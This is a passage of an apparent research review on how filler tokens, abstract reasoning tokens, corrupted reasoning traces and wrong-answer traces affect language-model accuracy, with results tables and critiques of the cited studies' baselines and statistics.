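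Baherwani and colleagues found a case that this account doesn't cover. They blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading anything before them, and filler still helped with multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. The model could not have used those positions to work on the problem. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, or just where the answer fell in the text. Filler can also hurt performance. With lists of animals or colours as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell to nearly zero because the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers.

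### Why the measurements disagree

*Think Fast* (June 2026) found practically no effect of filler across a broad set of benchmarks. This is compatible with the July results, which came from tasks on which filler had a good chance of helping. Baherwani and colleagues chose very short questions so that 100 extra tokens would greatly increase the number of positions available for computation. A benchmark question of several hundred words already gives the network several hundred positions. For their fact-addition tasks, Brauer and colleagues used facts with a single numerical value and, when only one fact was involved, kept just those that the model reliably knew. The model then had only to retrieve the value and do a sum, a short computation that it can spread across positions.

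Filler can't help on many benchmark questions. Some require a derivation too long for the model's layers, some the model already answers correctly, and some it would get wrong with any amount of filler. The average improvement across a benchmark can therefore be close to zero even if filler helps a great deal on a few questions. Greenblatt's problems also involved a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that the results would look the same if filler helped only with arithmetic.

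Filler probably helps with more than arithmetic. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, it also helped both models name a particular letter of a capital city or chemical element, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) found that writing a reasoning trace helps models recall even simple facts, partly because the network does hidden work while producing the tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reported gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. Smaller models tended to benefit from almost any kind of filler, but long runs of a padding token sharply lowered most models' accuracy. Because the effects depend so much on which token is used, they are hard to attribute to extra computation alone.

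Training on filler has not made the gains from filler more dependable. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences for certain kinds of filler and improved its performance on the tasks, but neither method produced an advantage from filler that lasted at test time.

### Random tokens that acquire a use

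In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 new tokens that had no meaning at the start and trained the models to choose among them. The tokens can therefore vary from problem to problem, unlike dots. They call the method Abstract Chain-of-Thought, or Abstract-CoT.

In the first stage, each training example contains the problem, a normal written trace, a run of randomly chosen new tokens, and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written trace, but the answer tokens cannot. Information in the written trace can therefore reach the answer only through the hidden states at the new tokens. In the second stage, the researchers remove the written trace. The model generates its own run of new tokens from the problem alone, and they train it to give the correct answer after that run. They repeat both stages three times, and after the first round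 the model also chooses the new tokens in the first stage. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, using another language model to score the responses.

The table shows results for the open model Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The token counts include the final response.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 |
| Answers alone | 85.8 | 394 |
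| Written traces | 89.8 | 1,522 |
| Abstract-CoT before reinforcement learning | 88.0 | 173 |
| Written traces, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 |
| Abstract-CoT with reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 |

Before reinforcement learning, Abstract-CoT kept 55% of the gain that written traces gave over training on answers alone. Fine-tuning with identical pause tokens made the model worse. On AIME 2025, a harder test, Abstract-CoT scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written traces with reinforcement learning. But it used 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be abstract. The rest were ordinary text, which may well have included worked reasoning, so the score doesn't show that abstract tokens can replace a long derivation.

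Ramji and colleagues tested whether token order mattered by shuffling the trained model's abstract trace before it answered. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the untrained model. Before reinforcement learning, the same shuffling lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. The model had apparently come to use information in the token order, although part of the drop may have occurred because it had never answered after a shuffled trace.

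Results with vocabularies of different sizes also suggest that the choice of token matters. Accuracy rose as the number of available tokens grew from one towards 64, then levelled off or declined slightly. With only one token, the model has no choice to make, and the trace is just a row of dots. Each token chosen from 64 can pass up to six bits of information back into the network's first layer, so abstract tokens can carry a result from one pass to the next, as a written number does, even though a reader couldn't tell what the result is.

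## Altered digits and reordered steps in long reasoning traces

Reasoning models typically try an approach, check it, find a mistake and start again, and an explanation of 36 tokens is too short for that. Li and colleagues, mainly at Berkeley, corrupted traces of this longer kind. Their model kept most of its improvement when they randomised 70% of the digits in its training traces, but lost most of it when they put all the steps in random order. These results support a narrower claim than the conclusion in the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", because randomising every digit left the model almost unable to answer anything, and reordering steps damages their content too.

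### The training data and the alterations

The clean training set consists of 4,618 correct responses that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, generated for mathematics problems. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set and, separately, on each altered version. Each response begins with "thoughts", a long trace with checks and false starts, followed by a "solution", a tidy step-by-step explanation that ends in the answer.

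In some experiments, Li and colleagues altered the content of the traces by replacing digits with random ones or removing reflective phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check". They also trained a model on about 4,600 traces that reached wrong answers.

To alter structure, they had another language model split the thoughts into steps, starting a new step at each instance of backtracking, self-checking or other change of direction. They then shuffled steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems' traces. They call this replacement "insertion", although it keeps the trace at about its original length.

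One of their sample problems is to find how many integers n make √((log n² − (log n)²) ÷ (log n − 3)) a real number, with logarithms to base 10. With x = log n, the fraction becomes x(2 − x) ÷ (x − 3), which must not be negative, and the answer is 901. The table shows each alteration applied to a simplified line from such a trace.

| Alteration | What the student sees in training |
|---|---|
| None | Wait, let me test n = 10. Then x = 1 and the fraction is 1 × 1 ÷ (−2), so n = 10 fails. |
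| Wrong-answer trace | So n runs from 100 to 999, which makes 900 values. (This misses n = 1.) |
| 70% of digits randomised | Wait, let me test n = 47. Then x = 1 and the fraction is 8 × 3 ÷ (−2), so n = 90 fails. |
| All digits randomised | Wait, let me test n = 36. Then x = 8 and the fraction is 5 × 0 ÷ (−7), so n = 62 fails. |
| Keywords removed | Test n = 10. Then x = 1 and the fraction is 1 × 1 ÷ (−2), so n = 10 fails. |
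| Shuffled steps | The original line, but at the start of the trace, before any step has defined x |
| Deleted steps | Nothing; the trace jumps from the previous step to the next one |
| Inserted steps | Alternatively, seat the three girls first, which leaves four gaps for the boys. |

### How much of the gain survived

The next table gives percentage answer accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The last column is the share of gain retained, with the model before fine-tuning as the baseline.

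| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average | Gain retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0 |
| Clean | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 100 |
| Wrong-answer | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 | 73 |
| Digits randomised, 20% | 88.4 | 30.0 | 82.5 | 57.2 | 64.5 | 85 |
| Digits randomised, 50% | 87.6 | 36.7 | 77.5 | 55.0 | 64.2 | 83 |
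| Digits randomised, 70% | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 | 64 |
| Digits randomised, 100% | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | −424 |
| Keywords removed, 20% | 87.2 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 67 |
| Keywords removed, 50% | 87.6 | 36.7 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 97 |
| Keywords removed, 100% | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 | 72 |
| Steps shuffled, 33% | 85.6 | 33.3 | 75.0 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 67 |
| Steps shuffled, 67% | 82.0 | 26.7 | 72.5 | 47.6 | 57.2 | 25 |
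| Steps shuffled, 100% | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 | 16 |
| Steps deleted, 33% | 88.2 | 23.3 | 80.0 | 57.7 | 62.3 | 67 |
| Steps deleted, 67% | 84.2 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 48.1 | 53.5 | −5 |
| Steps deleted, 100% | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 | −38 |
| Steps inserted, 33% | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 57.2 | 63.7 | 78 |
| Steps inserted, 67% | 81.8 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | −18 |
| Steps inserted, 100% | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 | −79 |

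Li and colleagues' table gives the average score before fine-tuning as 56.7%, but the four scores average 54.2%, a figure they use elsewhere in the paper. The error reduces the apparent gain from training on clean traces from 12.2 points to 9.6. With the 56.7% figure, wrong-answer traces would keep 67% of the gain and traces with 70% random digits would keep 55%. Fully shuffled traces would appear to leave the model slightly worse than before training, when they actually left it slightly better.

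The averages are also noisy, because the 30-problem AIME 2024 and the 40-problem AMC 2023 count as much as the larger tests. On AIME, the gain from training on clean traces is seven problems, and the ten-point drop after training on wrong-answer traces is three problems. The standard error of a four-test average is almost 3 points.

Scores also vary among models trained on clean traces. Li and colleagues trained four more models on 7,000 or 17,000 clean QwQ traces, updating all the weights in some and only a small set of added weights in others. Their averages on the same four tests range from 62.0% to 66.5%. Ten of the 17 altered training sets gave averages in that range, including the wrong-answer traces, 70% random digits and all three sets with a third of the steps altered. The order of these ten therefore means little. For example, removing 20% of the keywords appears to do more harm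 than removing all of them.

So the contrast between structure and content comes entirely from the sets with at least two thirds of the steps altered. These losses are too large to be noise, and they also appear on OlympiadBench, a much larger test than AIME, where shuffling most or all of the steps removed nearly all of the gain. But altering 70% of the digits is hard to compare with altering all of the steps, because the steps make up the whole trace and digits only part of it. When Li and colleagues altered 100% of each, altering the digits did by far the most damage.

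Shuffled traces look better when the baseline is a model trained on the same problems and tidy solutions with all the thoughts deleted. That model scored 49.5%, worse than before fine-tuning. Training on short solutions from a public dataset lowered the average even further, to 43.8%, so short solutions seem to be bad training data for this model. Measured from 49.5%, training on fully shuffled thoughts kept 39% of the gain from clean ones, so even out of order, the thoughts taught the model something that the solutions did not.

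### Why randomising every digit was so much worse

Accuracy fell by about 4 points when Li and colleagues randomised 70% of the digits, and by another 59 points when they randomised the rest. The reason may be that at 70%, the right digit is still about five times as common as any other at a given position, even though almost every equation in the training data is false. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so the right digit appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time.

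Next-token training teaches the model these proportions. If the most probable token is chosen at each step, a model that can work out the right digit will write it, even though most of its training examples had a different one. When all the digits are randomized, each of the ten is equally likely, so the model can learn only to write numbers at random. Under this explanation, the model tolerates random digits because it can average out the errors, and it may write mostly correct numbers at test time. Checking the arithmetic in its traces would show whether it does.

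The collapse may also have come mostly from random digits in the solutions rather than in the thoughts. Li and colleagues state that they left the solutions intact when they shuffled, deleted or inserted steps, but they do not state this for the digits. If they randomised the digits in the solutions too, they trained the model to give random answers. The scores are some evidence that they did. The model still got 77.0% on MATH-500 when every step of the thoughts came from other problems and the solutions were intact, but only 5.4% when all digits were random.

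Randomizing digits also leaves much of a trace's content intact. In the logarithm problem, the key steps are substituting x for log n, factoring the numerator and checking the sign of each factor, and these are mostly written in words and letters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from traces with unreliable numbers, with up to 70% of the digits randomized. This is a much weaker claim than that content doesn't matter.

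### What reordering destroys

Shuffling keeps every step but makes much of the content useless, because a step often depends on the ones before it. The line "Then x = 1" means nothing until x has been defined. In a shuffled trace, the result 901 may also appear before any of the counting that produces it, and a student trained on that trace learns to write down results it has not yet calculated.

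The trained models' outputs fit this description. When a model was trained on fully shuffled steps, over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The responses also referred to calculations that the model had never made. They averaged 18,054 tokens on AIME, compared with 13,088 for the clean model, so shorter responses cannot explain the lower accuracy.

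When every step in a trace is replaced with steps from other problems, the result is like a swapped trace, except that its steps come from several problems instead of one. The length of the trained model's reasoning no longer depended on the difficulty of the problem. It averaged between 5,100 and 5,400 tokens on all four tests, whereas the clean model averaged 3,551 on MATH-500 and over three times as many on AIME. Its accuracy was the lowest of any model trained on altered steps, although Valmeekam and colleagues' maze model did well after training on traces from other mazes.

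Order seems to matter less when models read a trace than when they have to write one, as with scrambled explanations. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models received finished traces and had to extract the answer. Reordering the lines made almost no difference, and accuracy was still 83% after the researchers also removed all the ordinary prose, but the models needed the numbers and the stated answer.

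Even a subtler reordering may harm a student that must write its own traces. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) wanted to publish traces that people could follow but competitors could not benefit from training on. They moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of its reasoning and removed self-talk such as "Hmm". People who compared the versions mostly judged them equally informative, but a 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.9% on AIME 2024 after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.2% on the originals. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited computation a model can do per token, which makes it hard to produce a conclusion before deriving it. However, removing the self-talk may account for part of the drop.

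Deleting steps from a trace does not always do as much harm as Li and colleagues found. Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *EPiC*, deleted a random half of the steps from 93,000 traces and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. It scored 88.0% on MATH-500, compared with 90.2% after training on the full traces. Cutting the middle half of each trace instead barely lowered the score. Such a cut breaks the logical connection between steps at only one point. MATH-500 is also the easiest of the four tests Li and colleagues used, and the one on which deletion did the least harm in their experiments.

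Training on reasoning that is cut off partway can be worse than training on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned from a stronger model's examples to carry out tasks on websites. It completed 41.5% of tasks after training with full reasoning, 33.6% with the reasoning removed, and 26.8% with each block of reasoning cut to its first 250 characters. The student probably learned to break off its own reasoning, much as Li and colleagues' student learned to start with "Alternatively".

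### What "structure" means

Li and colleagues use "structure" for the way steps build on one another, including reflection and backtracking. Other papers define it differently. Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, turn each trace into a tree. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) counts facts and intermediate values as part of a trace's "semantic reasoning structure", so its definition covers most of what Li and colleagues call content. Li and colleagues' random shuffle moves both steps that depend on each other and steps that don't. To separate order from content, an experiment could compare reordering independent steps, such as two cases in a proof, with reordering dependent ones.

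In *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) sort the moves in a trace into four behaviours: routine work, deep reasoning, self-reflection and exploration. They define the trace's structure as a table of how often each behaviour follows each of the others. These tables are nearly the same for traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with correlations above 0.9.

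They then used the tables to generate new traces. A random process chose each next behaviour with the frequencies found in QwQ's traces, and an ordinary model without reasoning training wrote a step of that kind. After training on 20,000 such traces, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.3% to 32.3%. The average reached 35.7% with real QwQ traces and 27.8% with traces that the ordinary model wrote without the tables. Traces generated from the tables therefore produced 67% of the gain from real traces, compared with 24% for those written without them.

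This is better evidence for structure than the shuffling experiment, because the recipe adds an arrangement of steps without destroying anything. But the ordinary model was still working on the actual problem, so its steps had relevant content. The recipe may also have made the traces longer.

Another result from Chen and colleagues counts against this definition of structure. The tables for R1 and gpt-oss have a correlation of 0.95, yet the base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 19.5% after training on R1's traces and 33.7% after training on gpt-oss's. They infer that small differences in structure have large effects. It is at least as likely that the traces differ in something the tables leave out, such as how clear or correct the steps are.

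The two studies agree that reflective keywords matter less than the behaviour they signal. Chen and colleagues replaced words like "wait" with alternatives, or removed them while keeping the behaviour. Students learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, it used reflective keywords 45 times as often as before fine-tuning but was no more accurate.

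### Imitating the style of a reasoning model

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, added a reasoning model's style to another model's traces. They prompted GPT-4o, which had no special reasoning training, to work through problems in R1's style, with explicit stages and phrases like "Wait" and "What if". They kept about 18,000 traces with correct answers and trained three student models on them. For comparison, they trained the same students on R1's own traces, on answers alone, and on GPT-4o's traces after a smaller model had edited them to end in a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

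| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Answers alone | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o imitations, edited to end wrongly | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o imitations | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

Relative to training on answers alone, the imitations gave 85% of the gain that R1's traces gave for Llama, 95% for Ministral and 45% for Qwen. These figures do not isolate the effect of style, because GPT-4o's traces also contained sound reasoning that led to correct answers. Training on GPT-4o traces in its usual style would have shown how much the imitation added. Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning.

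Substance mattered a great deal in the edited traces, which kept only 30% to 32% of the gain from the unedited imitations for all three students. Li and colleagues' wrong-answer traces kept 73%, or 81% when measured from the model trained on solutions without thoughts. Those traces are QwQ's failed attempts, which lead to their own wrong answers, while the edited traces, by Lippmann and Yang's account, contain correct reasoning up to the answer. A student could learn from the edited traces to reason correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow.

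One result does suggest that the traces drew out abilities the student already had. When prompted to use the imitation style, GPT-4o solved five AIME 2024 problems (16.7%). Qwen also solved five before training, but it solved 14 (46.7%) after training on traces that GPT-4o had written in that style. This improvement cannot have come simply from copying what GPT-4o could do.

Weaker students may have less ability for long traces to draw out. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's reasoning for 1,000 hard problems made it less accurate. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues trained students of about one billion parameters or less on long traces and found a small set of directions in the weight changes that carried the traces' style. Removing those directions largely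 eliminated the reflective words and long monologues. But training had made most of the students less accurate on MATH-500, and none of the edits to their weights raised average accuracy above its level before training.

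## Training on reasoning that reaches the wrong answer

In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, a student model trained on wrong-answer traces gained 73% as much as one trained on clean traces, but the experiment used only one student model and some very small tests. Two later studies used more student models and more data, and both found that models improved after training on traces that all ended in wrong answers. On most mathematics tests, these models came close to models trained on correct traces, but on a number puzzle called Countdown they were only about half as accurate.

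### How one slip spoils an answer

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how mild this corruption can be. A student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The task is to count the possible choices. The table shows how Google's open model Gemma-2-27B-IT counted them in a trace that reached the wrong answer.

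| Case | Correct count | Count in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| English, algebra, geometry and one other course | 3 | 3 |
| English, algebra and two of the three other courses | 3 | 6 |
| English, geometry and two of the three other courses | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 15 |

The trace correctly splits the problem into cases and adds them up. Its only mistake, made twice, is miscounting the ways to choose two courses from three. Another trace from the same model reaches the correct answer but is arguably worse, because it counts the first case three times and 3 + 3 + 3 happens to equal 9.

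Chandra and colleagues checked ten wrong-answer and ten correct-answer traces from each model by hand. Six of Gemma's wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of its correct-answer traces contained wrong reasoning. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the counts were seven and two. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

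A longer trace has more chances for a wrong step that spoils the answer, but each wrong step makes up a smaller share of the trace. Suppose a trace has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and any wrong step spoils the answer. About 64% of traces then end in a wrong answer, but those traces average only 1.6 wrong steps, so 92% of their steps are right. Almost all of the training loss on such a trace therefore comes from teaching the student correct steps.

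Errors also do less harm if they vary, because the right step is then still the most common one, as with partly randomised digits. But *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that, over repeated attempts, a mathematics model fails often on some problems and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. Those attempts would give a student model many examples of the same mistake.

### Human solutions against a model's mistakes

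Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small models on human-written solutions, solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT that reached the correct answer, and solutions from the same model that reached a wrong one. For each training problem, they sampled 64 solutions from Gemma and tried to keep one of each kind. They used the mathematics datasets MATH and GSM8K, as well as Countdown, which has no human-written solutions and requires the solver to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target.

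The table shows the highest accuracy each model reached during training, in per cent.

| Training data | MATH-500, Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None, but four worked examples in the prompt | 17 | 19 | 25 | 39 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
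| Human solutions | 17 | 19 | 29 | 39 | – | – | – |
| Wrong-answer traces | 19 | 23 | 40 | 59 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Correct traces | 23 | 22 | 38 | 58 | 36 | 38 | 34 |

Models trained on wrong-answer traces did better than those trained on human solutions on both mathematics sets. The margin on MATH-500 is small, but it remained for Gemma-2-2B when Chandra and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. Gemma's average scores were 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with correct ones. Llama's advantage appears only in its best score, since it averaged 15% with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 53% on MATH-500 before training, and none of the training data improved it much.

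The share of the gain retained depends heavily on the baseline. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH-500, training on wrong-answer traces kept 64% of the gain over the untrained model, but only 33% when the untrained model was given four worked examples. On Countdown, the shares across the three models were 44% to 55% without examples and 23% to 36% with them. A model that scores zero without examples and 16% with them probably lacks knowledge of the answer format as much as the skill, and it can learn the format from wrong-answer traces.

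Wrong-answer traces are so much worse on Countdown because the answer to a Countdown problem is the whole calculation, and a wrong answer means that the search failed. In one example, the numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86 and the target is 57. The correct trace reaches (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. The wrong one reaches 63 − 6 = 57 but never makes the 6 from the other numbers, and it ends with a calculation that comes to 31. Training on such traces teaches the student to stop searching and submit a calculation that misses the target.

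Chandra and colleagues also report that wrong programs worked better than human-written ones as training data for coding. They prompted the teacher model to write only code, with no comments or explanations, so this result concerns wrong answers without reasoning traces.

### How wrong the steps can be

If wrong-answer traces work because most of their steps are sound, traces made up of unsound steps should not work. Chandra and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma-2-27B-IT to write solutions in which every step used invented formulas. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The fabricated solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3.

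They trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these fabrications and correct traces. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% with no fabrications to 18% when a quarter of the traces were fabricated, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were. The model scored 12% before this training. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19%, about the same as the mixture with a quarter fabricated.

In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) made a similar comparison using only wrong-answer traces. They trained four student models on correct traces, then added wrong-answer traces with either many or few valid steps. Those with many valid steps raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while those with few lowered it for all four models. The gains are small and may partly reflect the extra data, but extra data cannot explain why the traces with few valid steps lowered accuracy.

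### Closeness to the student's own distribution

As a second explanation, Chandra and colleagues suggest that model-written traces resemble the student's own output. One measure of this is the loss before training, which is lower for text to which the student already assigns a higher probability. For Gemma-2-2B, the starting loss was 0.86 per token on human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on Gemma-2-27B-IT's traces, whether their answers were right or wrong. These losses correspond to a typical token probability of about 42% for human solutions and 56% for the traces.

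To test the idea, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without changing the logic. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which had reached 34% with correct synthetic traces. These gains are good evidence that wording matters, but less clear evidence that closeness does. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, fell by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrase may also have changed other things. In the published example, the paraphrase ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt asks for, and the human solution doesn't.

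Other results count against closeness as the main factor:

- The fabricated solutions had the same starting loss as the correct traces, between 0.55 and 0.59, and produced the worst accuracy of all.
- Gemma-2-2B's own wrong-answer traces should be closer to its distribution than anything else. After training on about 7,000 of them, it reached only 15%, compared with 17% for human solutions.
- Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained four models on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both sets covered the same 500,000 or so problems and had only correct answers. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and around 0.6 on gpt-oss's, but students of gpt-oss did better on average in all four cases, by 5 to 21 points.

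Li, Xi and colleagues blame R1's habit of branching into new ideas without following them through. When they removed the traces that branched most often, models trained on R1's remaining traces improved by up to 3.6 points on average. They also found that R1's traces contain many more tokens that the student predicts almost perfectly. These tokens lower the average loss without teaching the student anything, so average loss is a weak guide to a trace's usefulness. Closeness may help explain why correct human solutions make poor training data for these models, but it cannot explain the gap between 19% for wrong-answer traces and 23% for correct ones, since both kinds of trace are equally close.

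### The behavioral hypothesis

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger comparison. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in correct answers and 25,778 in wrong ones. They trained separate student models on the two sets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, with the model before fine-tuning as the baseline.

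| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong-answer traces | Gain retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79 |

Across these runs and a second set with a different loss function, training on wrong-answer traces kept 94.7% of the gain from training on correct-answer ones. Llama is the exception in the table, although it kept 95% with the other loss function. The traces in these runs averaged about 1,300 tokens, but traces of about 9,000 tokens, which the same teacher wrote in its "thinking" mode, gave a similar result. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5% after training on the correct long traces and 44.4% after training on the wrong ones, which kept 92% of the gain.

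Yu, Liang and colleagues explain this with a "behavioral hypothesis" that students mainly learn structured ways of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and use them to organise knowledge they already have. They contrast these behaviours with "factual knowledge", which includes the problem's constraints and the results of intermediate calculations. In their example, a wrong-answer trace for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004 uses cancellation, which is the right method and would work on similar problems, but starts counting from the wrong term and gets 503/2 instead of 502.

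If students memorised facts from their training data, a student trained on wrong answers should do badly on those same problems. But after training on wrong traces, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, almost as high as the 36.4% it reached with correct traces. However, the student saw an average of almost nine wrong traces per problem, and where their answers differed, there was no single wrong answer to memorise.

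They also trained two larger students only on problems those students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base, with many correct traces for each. The students improved nearly as much as they did with 3,000 random problems, so they can't have needed new answers. This fits the hypothesis well, but because the traces were correct, the experiment doesn't show that students can improve without sound reasoning.

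Before training on traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 6.9% per attempt but solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised the share solved at least once to 57.5%, and training on wrong-answer traces raised it to 56.1%. Most of the gain in average accuracy therefore came from solving more reliably the problems the model could already solve occasionally. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on answers alone, so it doesn't show how much of this gain requires a trace.

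In another experiment, Yu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces, and it averaged 20.4%. Adding five wrong-answer traces for each correct one raised this to 26.4%, about the same as training on all 22,222 correct traces. The benefit shrank when they started with more correct traces. Because the mixture was six times as large as the original set, the result shows that adding wrong-answer traces is better than adding no data, but not how they compare with 2,560 more correct ones.

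"Behaviour" here includes much of what other researchers would call content, such as choosing the right cases or spotting a cancellation, which involve mathematics as well as style. Yu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong-answer traces are nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies best to local errors rather than to reasoning that has failed completely.

### Whether the two sets cover the same problems

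A model fails more often on hard problems, so its wrong-answer traces come disproportionately from them. If it solves an easy problem in 15 of 16 attempts and a hard one in 2 of 16, the wrong-answer set gets one trace from the easy problem and 14 from the hard one. Student models trained on wrong-answer traces may therefore benefit from harder problems or longer reasoning, which would hide some of the damage from the errors.

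Neither study rules this out by matching the problems exactly. On MATH, Chandra and colleagues had 5,809 correct and 6,076 wrong traces for 7,500 problems. If each set has one trace per problem, about 4,400 problems appear in both, about 1,400 that the teacher never got wrong appear only in the correct set, and about 1,700 that it never got right appear only in the wrong set. The mismatch is worse on GSM8K, where they had only 594 wrong-answer traces and compared them with 594 random traces from 6,913 correct ones. GSM8K is also where wrong-answer traces appeared to do better than correct ones, but only by one or two points, which harder problems could easily explain.

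Yu, Liang and colleagues didn't match their sets by problem either, but difficulty probably matters less in their experiment. Their student models did almost as well when trained on easy problems as on random ones. The number of different problems also had little effect: with a similar total number of traces, each of the four students' average scores differed by at most 1.2 points between 500 and 16,000 problems. The wrong-answer traces didn't make the students' responses much longer. They were at most 4% longer with the standard loss and 3% to 11% longer with the other one. A cleaner test would use one correct and one wrong trace of similar length for every problem.

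### Better results outside the training subject

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that training on wrong-answer traces can work better than training on correct ones when the test is out of distribution. They trained five student models on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B, using about 3,600 correct traces, as many wrong ones, or a balanced mixture. They tested the students on mathematics and on three general benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

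| Student | Mathematics, correct traces | Mathematics, wrong-answer traces | General, correct traces | General, wrong-answer traces | General, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

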